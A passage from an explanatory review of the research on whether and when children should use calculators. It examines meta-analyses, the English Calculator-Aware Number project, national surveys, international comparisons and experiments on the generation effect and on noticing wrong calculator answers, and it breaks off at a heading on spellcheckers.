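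The later review is also weaker evidence about young children than its size suggests, because 22 of its 54 studies concerned graphing calculators, which students mostly use in secondary school. Barton compiled 52 studies of the same kind of technology, some of them using computer algebra, in courses from beginning algebra to college calculus. Of 51 results on written procedures, 33 showed no significant difference, nine favoured the technology and nine favoured working without it. Results on conceptual understanding were much more favourable, with 66 of 88 favouring the technology. But most of the researchers who tried to isolate the technology's effect, by keeping factors such as the curriculum, textbook, homework and teacher the same, found no difference in overall achievement. Some of the apparent benefit may have come from better lessons.

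### The loss at Grade 4

Hembree wrote that sustained calculator use in Grade 4 "appears to damage students' basic skills". The journal article was milder, concluding that calculators "may not be appropriate for use at all times". According to Barton, students of average ability lost ground in computation. Those students did better than the control group at problem solving, and calculator use had no apparent effect on low-ability or high-ability fourth graders.

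The evidence for the loss is thin. It rests on seven effect sizes, which may come from fewer than seven trials, since the 79 reports yielded more than six effect sizes each on average. The result is statistically significant, but testing many grades raises the chance of a false alarm. If calculators made no difference at any age and a reviewer tested twelve grades separately at the usual threshold, each grade would have a 1 in 40 chance of showing a significant loss by chance. The probability of at least one such loss would be 1 − (39/40)¹², or about 26 percent.

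Grade 4 may also differ because of what children were learning that year, which is a plausible explanation but one that came after the result. Dean explains that American children usually met the twos and fives in Grades 2 and 3 and were expected to master all the multiplication facts in Grade 4. A child who keys in 7 × 8 sees 56 without having to recall it, and so misses some of the practice that makes recall automatic. A 14-year-old who does the same during an algebra problem loses much less, having learned the fact years before. On this account, the effect depends on whether the calculator does what the child is learning to do, which is most likely in Grade 4. Someone could have found a similar explanation for a loss in Grade 3 or Grade 5.

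If the explanation is right, calculators should do the most harm in a fourth-grade unit on multiplication facts. Dean tested such a unit and found no significant difference, even in the classes that used calculators for everything. Dean also summarizes an earlier trial by Eckmier, in which low-achieving fourth graders used calculators from September to June and did only half the written work of the control classes. They did no worse on a standardized test. In a trial by A. W. Wilson that lasted more than seventeen weeks, fourth graders learning to multiply by two-digit numbers used calculators to check their work, without apparent harm.

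None of these trials was large enough to rule out a loss of the size Hembree and Dessart found. A trial needs about 700 students in each group (16/0.15²) to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, and more if whole classes are assigned to a treatment together. Dean's trial had 137 students in all. The three trials also fall within the years Hembree searched, so some of them may be among the seven effects.

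Later reviews neither confirmed the loss nor ruled it out. Barton reports that a 1996 meta-analysis by Smith, which added more than 30 studies, found no significant difference in overall achievement in Grades 4, 5, 6 or 11, so Grade 4 no longer stood out. But overall achievement is broader than unaided computation, so a loss in computation alone might not show. Ellington found neither gain nor loss on unaided tests for average students, but pooled kindergarten to Grade 8, so a small loss in a single grade might not show there either. The two findings are also not independent, because 87.5 percent of Smith's studies overlap with Ellington's. International survey data also look less favourable to calculators at about age 9 than at 13, though surveys cannot easily separate cause from effect.

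The Grade 4 result is therefore a reason for caution while children are learning number facts, but it is too weak to support a calculator ban at a particular age. Even if the loss is real, it may depend on what the children were studying rather than their age, and another country may teach multiplication tables a year earlier or later.

### Calculators alongside ordinary teaching

Hembree's favourable conclusion applied to calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". Ellington attached the same condition to the main findings, which came from trials where both groups had equivalent teaching apart from the calculator. Students in the calculator classes still had a teacher who explained multiplication and a textbook with exercises. In three of Dean's five calculator classes, they also worked out every answer themselves before using the calculator.

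People who cite these reviews often leave that condition out. The trials support the claim that a school can add calculators to a normal arithmetic course without much effect on written skills, but not the claim that it can drop written arithmetic because students have calculators, which few of the researchers tried. A school that taught less long division to save time, or whose pupils used calculators for homework set as written practice, would be doing something different from what the trials tested.

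The condition also makes it harder to say why the average effect was so small. Calculators may do little harm to arithmetic, or the teaching may have made up for whatever practice the students missed. Dean found that the time needed to teach the facts did not seem to depend on calculator use, which suggests that teachers did not have to add lessons. But the pupils also knew they would take a test without a calculator at the end of the unit, or at least had just taken one at the start.

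### Missing studies and later tests

A meta-analysis can only pool the studies that its author finds. If researchers publish only the trials that show a benefit, the average will be too high. Ellington checked for this with a fail-safe number, an estimate of how many missing studies it would take to overturn a result. In a simple version of the calculation, the 19 studies of aided operational skills have an average effect of 0.32, so their effects add up to about 6.1. Bringing the average down to 0.10 would take about 42 missing studies with no effect, for a total of 61. That many is unlikely, but the calculation assumes that the missing studies average zero, and fewer would be enough if some of them showed harm.

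Unpublished dissertations give some protection against missing studies, because universities keep them whatever the result. They made up 40 of the 52 studies in Barton's review. The average effect on unaided computation is already close to zero, so it is hard to guess whether including the missing studies would raise or lower it.

A more serious gap is that most researchers tested students as soon as the lessons ended, and students may later forget what they knew then. Ellington found so few delayed tests that the results on retention were not statistically significant. Ellington found even less evidence on transfer, which is whether what students learn carries over to other work, and could not analyse it.

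Dean lists six earlier trials that included a delayed test, given two weeks to three and a half months after the lessons. In three of them, the calculator group did worse over time relative to the comparison group. In Vaughn's trial with ninth graders who were behind in mathematics, the calculator group was ahead at the end of the course but not two weeks later. Hohlfeld had fifth graders practise multiplication facts for eight minutes a day on programmed calculators that gave immediate feedback. They were ahead of pupils who practised on paper both at the end and a month later, but not after three and a half months. In Allen's trial, the groups were level at the end, but a month later the control group was ahead on the metric system.

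These three results are concerning, but they do not prove that what students learn with calculators fades faster. A gap can be significant on one test and fall just short of significance on the next, even if its size barely changes. In the other three trials, and in Dean's, the delayed test gave the same result as the first. Dean concluded that students who used calculators retained their skills about as well as they had first learned them. That fits most of the trials but overlooks the three exceptions.

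### The national panel of 2008

When the National Mathematics Advisory Panel reviewed the research in 2008, only 11 studies met its criteria for rigour, compared with the 133 in the two meta-analyses. Ten of the 11 were at least 20 years old, so they predated the spread of graphing calculators through American schools in the 1990s. The panel found that calculators had little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or the understanding of concepts over periods of up to a year. It limited that conclusion to the ways calculators were used in the 11 studies.

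The panel also said that the studies could not settle whether using calculators for several years from the early grades helps or harms children, because nobody had adequately investigated such long use. This question matters most for deciding when to introduce calculators, because a school that allows them in Grade 3 is in practice deciding about all the years that follow. A six-week trial with a textbook unit is poor evidence about the effects of using calculators for years.

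In the panel's national survey, algebra teachers' concerns included calculator use in earlier grades. Teachers who see students use a calculator to find 7 × 8 have good reason to worry about factoring, but they cannot tell whether the calculator caused the weakness or is only making up for it. The trials do not rule out their concern, because none of the 11 studies followed students for longer than a year, while these teachers' students may have used calculators for five years or more.

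The panel cautioned that calculators will harm fluency in computation to the degree that they impede automaticity. This is close to true by definition, since quick recall of number facts is part of fluency. The panel had no long-term evidence on how far calculators impede such recall, and it recommended high-quality research on the short-term and long-term effects of particular uses.

A short trial could easily miss a slow loss. Suppose each year of calculator use lowered students' written arithmetic scores by 0.05 standard deviations, and the losses added up. By the rule of thumb used above, a one-year trial would need about 6,400 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting the loss. After six years the loss would be 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 38th. A small yearly gain could also build up unnoticed.

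## Long-term projects and surveys of calculator use

The evidence on long-term calculator use comes from surveys and a few classroom projects, none of which used the random assignment that makes a short trial convincing. The most ambitious project was the English Calculator-Aware Number project (CAN). From 1986, children in CAN had a calculator available from about the age of six, and their teachers did not teach the standard written methods of arithmetic.

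### Calculators from the age of six

Hilary Shuard of Homerton College, Cambridge, led the project, which began with about 20 classes in some 15 schools and grew to include thousands of children. The Mathematics Centre's *Calculating Changes Background*, a web page that promotes calculators in primary schools, reprints parts of the project's 1991 report. The project's main principle was that children should use calculators as adults do, "at their own choice, whenever they wish to do so".

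Teachers therefore let children decide how to work something out. They stopped teaching column methods for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, because children could use a calculator when they could not do a calculation mentally. They spent the time on practical investigations, mental calculation and talking about numbers, and had children explain their methods to one another. Number work took up less than half of mathematics lessons.

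To add 47 and 38, a child in an ordinary class would write one number under the other, add 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1. Teachers in the project taught children to "smash up" the numbers instead, for example by adding 40 and 30 to get 70, then 7 and 8 to get 15, which makes 85. A child who found that too hard could use a calculator.

A six-year-old who enters 3 − 5 on a calculator gets a negative number, and one who enters 7 ÷ 2 gets a decimal. Duffin, who evaluated the project, found that many children met negative numbers and decimals much earlier than usual, as Foxman and Duffin report. According to *Exploit what we can do*, an article in the teachers' magazine Tes, teachers also used calculators to teach place value and to find out what a child had misunderstood.

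The teachers were enthusiastic. One was "constantly amazed at how much further on" the children were than under a traditional scheme, and all the original schools stayed to the end. This shows that ordinary teachers could run such a course and liked it. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence about arithmetic, because they were comparing their pupils with earlier classes from memory, and the project's designers had included no assessment of the children's progress.

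### What the project's pupils could do later

The education researcher Ken Ruthven and colleagues filled some of that gap in the 1990s by comparing schools that had taken part with schools that had not. At Key Stage 1 (ages 5 to 7), project children performed about as well as others overall, but more of them had very high or very low achievement, according to NRICH, a mathematics education website.

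The wider spread matters even though the averages were equal. Suppose two groups both average 50 points, with standard deviations of 10 and 12. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 in 100 children in the first group score below 35, compared with about 11 in 100 in the second. The second group also has more children with very high scores. If the project did widen the spread, leaving young children to choose their own methods may have suited the strongest but not some of the weakest.

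A 1998 study by Ruthven examined how pupils in the upper years of primary school did their calculations. Pupils in the former project schools used mental methods more often, and calculators less often, than pupils in the comparison schools. Hodgen and colleagues add that the project-school pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it.

Cambridge Mathematics' *How does the use of calculators in primary schools affect mathematics learning?* (2017), a short research summary that draws on a later review by Ruthven, is less positive and reports no clear overall long-term effect on pupils' results. Both accounts could be right if the project changed how pupils calculated more than it changed their scores. The safest reading is that pupils who spent years with calculators and without standard written methods did not become dependent on calculators or clearly outperform other pupils.

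Ruthven traced the difference in methods to what the schools had taught. The project schools had taught mental methods explicitly from an early age and expected pupils to regulate their own use of calculators. In the other schools, pupils had learned from daily rounds of "quickfire calculation" that mental arithmetic was something to do at once or give up. Given 198 + 57, a child with that experience may see no instant answer and reach for the calculator, while a child used to taking numbers apart can notice that it equals 200 + 55.

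A similar project ran in Australia from 1990 to 1994. Unlike the English project, it had control groups without calculators and tested the children throughout. Foxman and Duffin describe its results as very similar to the English ones. Cambridge Mathematics reports that children who had used calculators for a long time had a better grasp of number, especially place value. This makes it less likely that the English findings were peculiar to a few schools.

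Some evidence on dependence also comes from schools outside the projects. In *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up* (Stacey, 2014), a researcher at England's National Foundation for Educational Research describes what happened when the foundation removed calculators from a 30-question test for Year 5 (ages 9 to 10). Pupils who took it without a calculator scored slightly higher on average than a sample of similar ability who had used one two years earlier. They did significantly worse on only two questions.

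Stacey concluded that fears of dependence were largely unfounded, but the result would be the same if pupils got little out of a calculator. According to *Straker urges lessons on using calculators*, a news report in Tes, primary pupils had often failed to use their calculators in the national test paper that allowed them. The later group may also have had more practice working without calculators, since ministers were removing them from the tests taken at age 11.

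### Whether the calculators made the difference

The schools in CAN had agreed to take part, so their teachers were probably keener than most, and their pupils might have become good at mental arithmetic anyway. The teachers also had years of support from the project team. Foxman and Duffin warned against expecting other schools to get the same results just by reading the findings.

The project also changed several things at once. Its schools had both free calculators and mental methods, and Ruthven could compare them only with ordinary schools. Separating the two effects would also require schools with calculators alone and schools with mental methods alone. The short trials come closest to testing calculators alone, because they mostly added calculators to ordinary lessons, and their average effect on unaided computation was close to zero.

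England later came close to testing mental methods alone. The National Numeracy Strategy, a government programme introduced in 1999, put mental calculation at the centre of primary mathematics, and official advice at the time was that children under eight should not use calculators for routine sums. Brown, Askew and Millett (2003), in *How has the National Numeracy Strategy affected attainment and teaching*, gave the same test to more than 1,290 Year 4 pupils (ages 8 to 9) in 35 schools two years before the strategy began, and to more than 1,290 again two years after.

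The average June score rose from 62 to 65 percent, an effect size of 0.18. Scores on questions about mental strategies for addition and subtraction rose from 62 to 66 percent, while scores for rapid recall of multiplication and division fell from 80 to 78 percent. The study had no control group, so the researchers could not rule out other causes. Still, the results suggest that schools can improve mental calculation a little without giving six-year-olds free use of calculators, so some of what CAN achieved may not have been due to calculators.

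The same researchers seldom saw pupils discuss which method suited which calculation. Some teachers reinterpreted a child's explanation to match the method they had planned to teach that day. CAN had depended on children choosing between methods, and a national programme with its own consultants could not easily get teachers to encourage this. CAN's free access to calculators would have been easier for a school to copy than its teaching.

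Changes in policy make the follow-up harder to interpret. The children who started at six in 1986 were eight when the national curriculum arrived, and the project ended in 1992. As project schools adapted to the same curriculum and tests as everyone else, they would have become more like the comparison schools, which would shrink any difference Ruthven could find. The choice of willing schools would have exaggerated any difference, and nobody knows which influence was stronger.

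### What English surveys found

Surveys cover schools that never volunteered for a project, but the researchers only record what teachers already do, so it is hard to tell what effect calculators had. Either supporters or opponents of calculators could cite the national monitoring surveys of the 1980s. Between 1982 and 1987, calculators became much more widely available in English schools and scores on number questions fell, while scores in some other topics, such as probability and statistics, rose. Yet within the surveys, pupils who scored higher on number tended to have more experience with calculators. Foxman and Duffin suggest that better-off families may simply have been more likely to own a calculator.

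The Leverhulme Numeracy Research Programme was a more thorough survey. From 1997 to 2002, researchers at King's College London followed two groups of children in 40 primary schools, testing pupils, observing lessons and interviewing teachers. In 2008, Margaret Brown and colleagues reported that attainment was lower both where teachers rarely allowed calculators and where they allowed them on most days. Hodgen and colleagues take this as a sign that primary schools should use calculators in moderation and for clear purposes.

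Moderate use may well be best, but teachers choose how often to allow calculators, and they may base that choice on how well their pupils are doing. Suppose two Year 5 classes start the year ten points apart, and the teacher of the weaker class hands out calculators on most days so that the children can keep up with word problems. Both classes make the same progress, so they are still ten points apart in June. A researcher who compared their June scores would find that frequent use went with low attainment, although the calculators had done no harm.

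A study that follows the same children can adjust for their September scores, but not for everything a teacher knows about a class, such as a run of absences or a sense that the children are losing confidence. Teachers who avoid calculators may also be less sure of their mathematics or keep more closely to a textbook. The National Numeracy Strategy began halfway through the programme, so a change in calculator use could coincide with many other changes in teaching.

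### Comparing countries

The widest comparison uses the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which tests pupils in dozens of countries every four years. In 2007, the researchers also asked teachers whether their pupils could use calculators in mathematics lessons. Hodgen analysed the answers in 2012 and found that Year 5 pupils in countries with unrestricted use scored significantly lower than those in countries that restricted or banned calculators. In Year 9 (ages 13 to 14), pupils in countries with unrestricted use scored higher than those in countries with a ban.

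Many countries change their calculator rules between the ages of ten and fourteen, so the results do not establish that calculators harm ten-year-olds and help fourteen-year-olds. *A brief review of calculator usage in mathematics* (Grayson, 2013) summarizes the same data for an English examinations body. In Singapore, more than 90 percent of teachers of the younger pupils did not permit calculators, but fewer than 2 percent of teachers of the older pupils banned them. Singapore therefore counts as a country with a ban in the comparison of ten-year-olds and as a permissive country in the comparison of fourteen-year-olds.

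Four imaginary countries show what this can do. Their scores are the same at both ages, and calculators have no effect on them.

| Country | Average score | Calculators in Year 5 | Calculators in Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Banned | Unrestricted |
| B | 600 | Banned | Unrestricted |
| C | 500 | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| D | 400 | Banned | Banned |

In Year 5, the three countries with a ban average 533 and the permissive country scores 500. In Year 9, the three permissive countries average 567 and the country with a ban scores 400. Both of Hodgen's patterns appear because two high-scoring countries lifted their bans between Year 5 and Year 9. Singapore's rules are like those of A and B. Kuwait's are more like D's, since teachers of 80 percent of its pupils still did not allow calculators in Year 9.

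The data do not rule out that Singapore's 14-year-olds score well partly because they learned arithmetic without calculators first. But Singapore also differs from England in its textbooks, its teacher training and the help that parents pay for, and comparing averages cannot separate these influences.

English ministers used the same data to defend removing calculators from the tests taken at age 11. They said that 98 percent of ten-year-olds in England could use calculators in lessons, compared with an international average of 46 percent. Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* (2012) confirmed the figures but found no simple link between calculator access and attainment. Hong Kong restricted calculators more than England and came third in PISA, another international test. Hungary and Slovenia were also stricter than average but came 29th and 20th, while New Zealand,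 among the least restrictive, came 13th.

The 98 percent figure also counts permission rather than use. *Prop or tool*, an opinion piece in Tes, cites reports, made before the TIMSS survey, that only about 10 percent of English primary schools used calculators.

Grayson notes that the 2011 round of TIMSS did not cover calculator policy or classroom use, so it could not show whether practice had changed since 2007. The figures behind the English decision were therefore already five years old in 2012. Between 2003 and 2007, there was no common trend across countries. At Grade 4, calculator use rose significantly in five countries, including Hong Kong and Russia, and fell in New Zealand. At Grade 8, it rose in three countries and fell in four, including the United States.

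### The advice to use calculators regularly but not daily

In 2018 the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that reviews research for English schools, drew on this evidence to recommend that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day. It recommended that secondary pupils use them more often, so that they learn to decide when a calculator is worth using. The foundation also advised teachers to show pupils how to check a result. For example, before keying in 4271.3 × 289.6, pupils should work out that 4000 × 300 is 1,200,000. If the display then shows about 123,000, they know they have pressed a wrong key.

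The advice comes from the evidence review by Hodgen and colleagues, who rated the strength of the evidence on calculators as high. That rating fits the finding that calculators do not generally harm arithmetic, which is based on the two meta-analyses. It is too generous for the advice on frequency, which the reviewers based mainly on the Leverhulme survey and Hodgen's comparison of countries, with the small loss at Grade 4 as a further reason for caution. Hodgen and Brown had worked on the two surveys, so they knew the data well, but the review was not an independent check on how to interpret them.

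CAN's results fit poorly with the rule against daily use. Its pupils could use calculators whenever they liked, every day from the age of six. The follow-ups found no overall loss, and the pupils later used calculators less than other children did. Hodgen and colleagues cite the project in support of teaching mental methods alongside calculators, but it also suggests that counting days is the wrong way to limit use. The foundation's rule would forbid calculators on every desk even in a school that taught mental methods well, but would allow a school to set aside two days a week for keying in times tables.

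The case for freer use in secondary school is somewhat better. Older pupils have usually finished learning the arithmetic that a basic calculator does, and they need practice for examinations that allow calculators. But none of the studies tested a change at 11, which is just the age when most English children move to secondary school.

The foundation's main guidance for teachers, *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages 2 and 3* by Henderson, Hodgen and colleagues, does not include the rule on frequency. It advises schools to combine calculators with mental and written methods and to teach pupils to choose between them. The aim is for pupils to regulate their own use and so make "less (but better) use" of calculators, but the guidance gives no starting age or number of days. This guidance fits the evidence better than the 2018 advice, though it gives a head teacher less to write into a policy.

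Foxman and Duffin concluded in 1997 that there were two proven routes to being good with numbers. Schools could develop mental calculation before allowing calculators, as Switzerland did, or develop the two together, as CAN did. "Proven" is too strong, because the evidence for waiting comes largely from comparisons between countries, and the evidence for starting early comes largely from schools that were willing to try it. But both routes involve years of deliberate teaching of mental calculation, and Foxman and Duffin noted that Britain had not widely used either.

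## Experiments on whether to learn a skill before using a tool for it

The Calculator-Aware Number project changed children's tools and lessons together, so its results cannot show what a child misses by using a calculator instead of working out the answer. Psychologists have studied this in smaller experiments that controlled what the learner did on each problem. In one, children who knew few multiplication facts learned more from working out answers than from reading them off a calculator. In a college calculus course, by contrast, students lost little by using software for the procedures for most of the term and practising them at the end.

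### Producing an answer and reading one

People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* gives the example of an experiment in which one group filled in the missing letters of ALC-H-L while another saw the complete word. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move a learner from the 50th percentile to the 66th.

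A child who keys 7 × 8 into a calculator is like the group that saw the complete word. But most research on the effect has used words, and it is unclear whether the effect is larger or smaller for arithmetic. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects* reports that the meta-analysis found larger effects for easy tasks such as simple calculations, while *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!"* reports that the same meta-analysis found that difficulty made no difference. The second paper also reports that the advantage grows with the delay before the test, so a test given straight after a lesson may understate it.

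The effect is also less dependable for longer material. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* reports seven experiments with explanatory texts, only one of which found the advantage, and on a single measure. The principle is therefore a better guide to learning number facts than to learning from a textbook chapter.

### Third graders learning to multiply

In 2008 Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz reported a classroom test of the generation effect with third graders (roughly ages 8 to 9). For one class period, some children worked out the answers to multiplication problems themselves and others read them from a calculator. Both groups used a calculator to check, so the children who made mistakes still saw the right answer. The researchers then tested all the children on multiplication.

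Children who knew few multiplication facts at the start did better on the test if they had worked out the answers themselves. This advantage was smaller for children who knew more facts. Practising with a calculator neither helped nor harmed children who already had some skill, according to Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008). Rittle-Johnson concluded that children should first learn to calculate answers on their own, after which "using calculators is a fine thing to do, even for basic multiplication facts".

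During the lesson, the calculator group got through more problems and made fewer errors. A teacher watching would have seen those children doing better, although the weaker ones were learning less. Many of the children had never used a calculator before, and the researchers thought using one made the practice more fun.

The calculator affected these children differently even though they were all in the same grade, so a rule based on grade would not have separated them. The experiment therefore gives more support to basing calculator access on mastery of the skill than on age. It also suggests why average effects across whole classes, like those in the meta-analyses, can be close to zero while some children do worse.

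The experiment gives only limited evidence about which should come first, though. It lasted one lesson, and no child learned the facts and then moved on to a calculator. The researchers drew their conclusion about order by comparing children who knew different amounts, and those children may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they watched the display.

### An arithmetic nobody had practised

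Earlier experiments had given mixed results on whether students learn better by working out answers than by using a calculator. In McNamara (1995), *Effects of Prior Knowledge on the Generation Advantage*, for example, elementary school children learned simple multiplication either by computing the answers or by reading them from a calculator. One difficulty with such studies is that participants have already practised some of the problems, and the researcher cannot tell how much.

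Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs (2008), in *Why Do The Math?*, avoided this by using arithmetic with letters. To solve G + 4, a person counts four letters past G (H, I, J, K) and answers K. People who know the alphabet can work that out, but hardly anyone has memorized it. The researchers programmed a laptop to act as a calculator for these problems, and pressing G and then 4 displayed K.

Each of the 32 undergraduates practised six problems in their heads and six others with the laptop, going through each set 36 times. With either method, the screen showed the complete fact for a second and a half after every answer, so the students saw the facts in both sets equally often. After each kind of practice, they took a test, without the laptop, that mixed the six familiar problems with six new ones.

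On the test, students said they had recalled the answer instead of counting for 70 percent of the problems they had practised in their heads and 48 percent of those they had practised with the laptop. People can misjudge how they reached an answer, so the researchers also looked at response times. Counting on four letters takes longer than counting on two, but recalling an answer should take about the same time either way. Students solved the "+4" problems about as fast as the "+2" problems after practising without the laptop, but they were still slower on "+4" after practising with it, which suggests they were often still counting.

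The kind of practice made no difference on the new problems. Students who worked in their heads had learned particular facts but had not become better at counting through the alphabet, perhaps because they could already do that well. In the third-grade experiment, though, working out answers also seemed to help with problems the children had not studied. Those children were probably still learning how to multiply, so practice could improve their method as well as their memory.

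Students answered faster with the laptop during the first six rounds of practice, but they were faster without it in the last twelve, even though using it took only two key presses. This weakens the argument that a calculator frees as much attention as a memorized fact. Someone halfway through a longer problem has to stop to press the keys, whereas recalling a fact is faster and interrupts the work less.

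The students were also poor judges of what they had learned. After practising with the laptop, they estimated on average that they had memorized 3.9 of the six facts, but on the test they reported recalling the equivalent of 2.9. After practising in their heads, they estimated 3.3 and recalled 4.2. Pyke and colleagues suggest that an answer on a display can look so familiar that people believe they could have recalled it. If children make the same mistake, teachers need to test them without the calculator, rather than ask them, to find out whether they have mastered their tables.

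The participants were adults tested minutes after practising, and it is an open question whether learning strategies work equally well at all ages (Brod, 2020). The experimenters acknowledged that participants might have memorised the facts with much more practice on the laptop.

### Trying to remember before pressing the keys

Students in the alphabet experiment had to use the laptop on every problem assigned to it, including ones they already knew. In a 2011 experiment, *Calculator use need not undermine direct-access ability*, Pyke and LeFevre had some participants try to remember the answer first. According to LaCour and colleagues, these participants saw a problem such as B + 6 and had two seconds to recall the answer, too little time to count six letters. The calculator then appeared, and they had to use it.

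The researchers concluded that using a calculator does not have to weaken direct access, which means recalling an answer without calculating it. A likely reason is the testing effect. Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre (2018), in *Expediting arithmetic automaticity*, explain that trying to recall something during study makes it easier to recall later. Students skip that attempt when they use the calculator immediately. If they pause to try first, the calculator then supplies the answer as feedback.

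This suggests that teachers could stage access within a single problem by letting children use calculators for multiplication facts only after trying to remember the answer. The rule would need no starting age or mastery test, but it would be hard to enforce. In the laboratory the calculator was unavailable for two seconds, but in a classroom it is on the desk. The children who find recall hardest also have the most reason to skip the attempt. A child who has not yet come across 7 × 8 has no answer to recall and still needs to learn what the multiplication means.

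### Who notices a wrong answer

Teaching the skill first is also supposed to protect students from wrong calculator answers, which usually come from their own typing mistakes. The experiments with the falsified calculator tested university students, who had studied arithmetic for years in school. The table shows how many calculator users overrode a false answer or re-entered the calculation. The last of the three studies offered students who did well a chance to win a gift card.

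| Problem | Correct answer | Answer displayed | Noticed, no prize | Noticed, prize on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | Not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | Not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
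| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The researchers had tried errors of 30, 60 and 90 percent in pilot studies, but suspicion became much more common only at 120 percent. Students often accepted even a result that broke a basic rule. Half of 0.9 cannot be more than 0.9, yet most students accepted 3.45 as the answer.

Whether students noticed an error depended more on the wording of the problem than on their numeracy. In the second study, half the students saw the subtraction as just numbers, and half saw it as a question about a grandmother born in 1942, whose age in 1994 came out as 114. The division was either just numbers or a question about tuition fees. In the researchers' statistical model, a familiar setting multiplied the odds of noticing an error by about eight, while being one standard deviation more numerate multiplied them by about 1.7.

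Across the studies, raising the error from 15 to 120 percent made no significant difference when the problems were bare sums, but it did when they described something familiar. For example, a student can reject 114 as a grandmother's age without doing any subtraction. Knowledge of the world therefore helps people catch some errors that they would miss with arithmetic alone, at least if they don't usually estimate first. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research showing that students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it.

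In the first study, the researchers also delayed the calculator's answers by four seconds for some students, hoping they would use the time to estimate the result. The delay made no significant difference to how many noticed. Pyke and LeFevre's participants had been told to use their pause to remember the answer, so a pause may help only when students know what to do with it.

One problem in the second study had no false answer. Students had to simplify −5.25², which is about −27.56 because by convention the square comes first and the minus sign stays. Only 7 of 120 got it right. Most correctly multiplied 5.25 by itself but then decided that the minus signs cancelled. A calculator could not have prevented this mistake, because it was in a rule the students applied themselves.

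These studies show that having learned arithmetic is not enough to make people catch errors, so a school that delays calculators until children can subtract will still have to teach them to compare the display with a rough estimate. The studies did not vary when students had first used calculators, so they cannot show whether learning arithmetic first makes people better at catching errors.

### Calculus with the procedures left until last

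The strongest evidence for the opposite order comes from college calculus. Calculus involves both ideas, such as the rate at which something changes, and procedures for finding that rate from a formula. If a ball's height after *t* seconds is 20*t* − 5*t*² metres, the procedure gives its upward speed as 20 − 10*t* metres per second. Software can do this step, but the student still has to see that the ball is at its highest when its speed is zero, after two seconds.

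Most courses teach the procedures alongside the ideas and spend a lot of time on practice. *Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus Using the Computer* (Heid, 1988) reports an experiment that taught the ideas first. For the first 12 weeks of an applied calculus course, 39 students in two classes studied the ideas and used software to draw graphs and do the routine algebra. They practised the procedures themselves only in the last three weeks. Another class of 100 students practised them for all 15 weeks.

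The students who had used software understood the ideas better. On a final examination of routine skills they scored only a little lower than the larger class, although they had spent just a fifth of the course on those skills. A teacher who cares only about the procedures would still prefer the ordinary course.

Heid also drew on interviews and class transcripts, which can reveal more about understanding than an exam score. But the study compared whole classes, and the software classes had about 20 students each, while the comparison class had 100. Students in small classes can ask more questions, which may explain some of the software students' better understanding. Class size is less likely to explain why their procedural skills suffered so little, unless small classes also made the three weeks of practice unusually effective.

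The students were adults who had completed school algebra. They postponed the procedures of calculus, not the arithmetic and algebra that those procedures depend on. Heid's result therefore only weakly supports giving six-year-olds calculators before they can add.

### What reviews of symbolic algebra found

Later reviews suggest that the good result in Heid's course was not a fluke. Tokpah's 2008 meta-analysis of computer algebra systems pooled 102 effect sizes and found an average gain of 0.38, enough to move an average student to about the 65th percentile. Barton's earlier review found more benefit for understanding than for written procedures, as Heid had.

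Large trials of classroom software have been less encouraging. Dynarski and colleagues in 2007, and Campuzano and colleagues in 2009, found that digital tools had no statistically significant effect in ninth-grade algebra courses. These trials tested educational software more broadly, so their results do not directly contradict Tokpah's, but they give reason to doubt that a gain found by researchers who care about a tool will reappear when many ordinary schools adopt it.

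Tokpah's average also cannot show whether students should learn procedures by hand before using software, because it could combine classes that solved equations on paper for a month and then used software with classes that did the reverse. Nor does the average by itself show how much of the gain came from tests that allowed the software.

### When each order worked

*Should Students Learn Integration Rules?* (1990) sets out a skill-first rule for mathematical software. In each area of mathematics, students start with a "white-box" phase, in which they study the theory and work through examples in detail. In the "black-box" phase that follows, they may use software to solve problems in that area. For instance, students who have learned to factor by hand could let software do the factoring steps while they learn to integrate algebraic fractions. Tennessee's calculator rules have a similar structure.

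This principle for teachers is not based on an experiment, and Heid's students did well while following only part of it. They learned the theory first, as the principle requires, but did not work by hand until after they had used the software. Their results suggest that, at least in calculus, students can understand what a procedure is for before they can carry it out.

Learning the skill first worked better in the experiments where the skill was recalling a fact the learner did not yet know. The third-grade experiment suggests that the wait could be short. Children who already knew some multiplication facts lost nothing by using a calculator, so the results do not support Nick Gibb's proposal that children wait until they know every table by heart.

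Using the tool first worked well when students could learn the idea separately from the procedure, already knew the earlier mathematics, and had time set aside to practise the procedure afterwards. A school could easily drop the last condition, but if it followed Heid's first 12 weeks and then ran out of time for the remaining three, it would have no reason to expect the same examination results.

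None of these experiments directly compared practising by hand before using the tool with practising afterwards. Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz compared working out answers with reading them during a single lesson, and Heid compared software followed by practice with practice throughout. In a direct test, researchers would teach the same skill to similar students, giving half of them the tool before they practised by hand and the other half the tool afterwards. Both groups would spend the same time using the tool and the same time practising by hand, then take the same unaided test some months later. Without such a test, the advice to teach number facts before the calculator and calculus concepts before the procedures rests on experiments that differed in the students' age, the subject and what the researchers measured.

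## Experiments on spellcheckers and learning to spell

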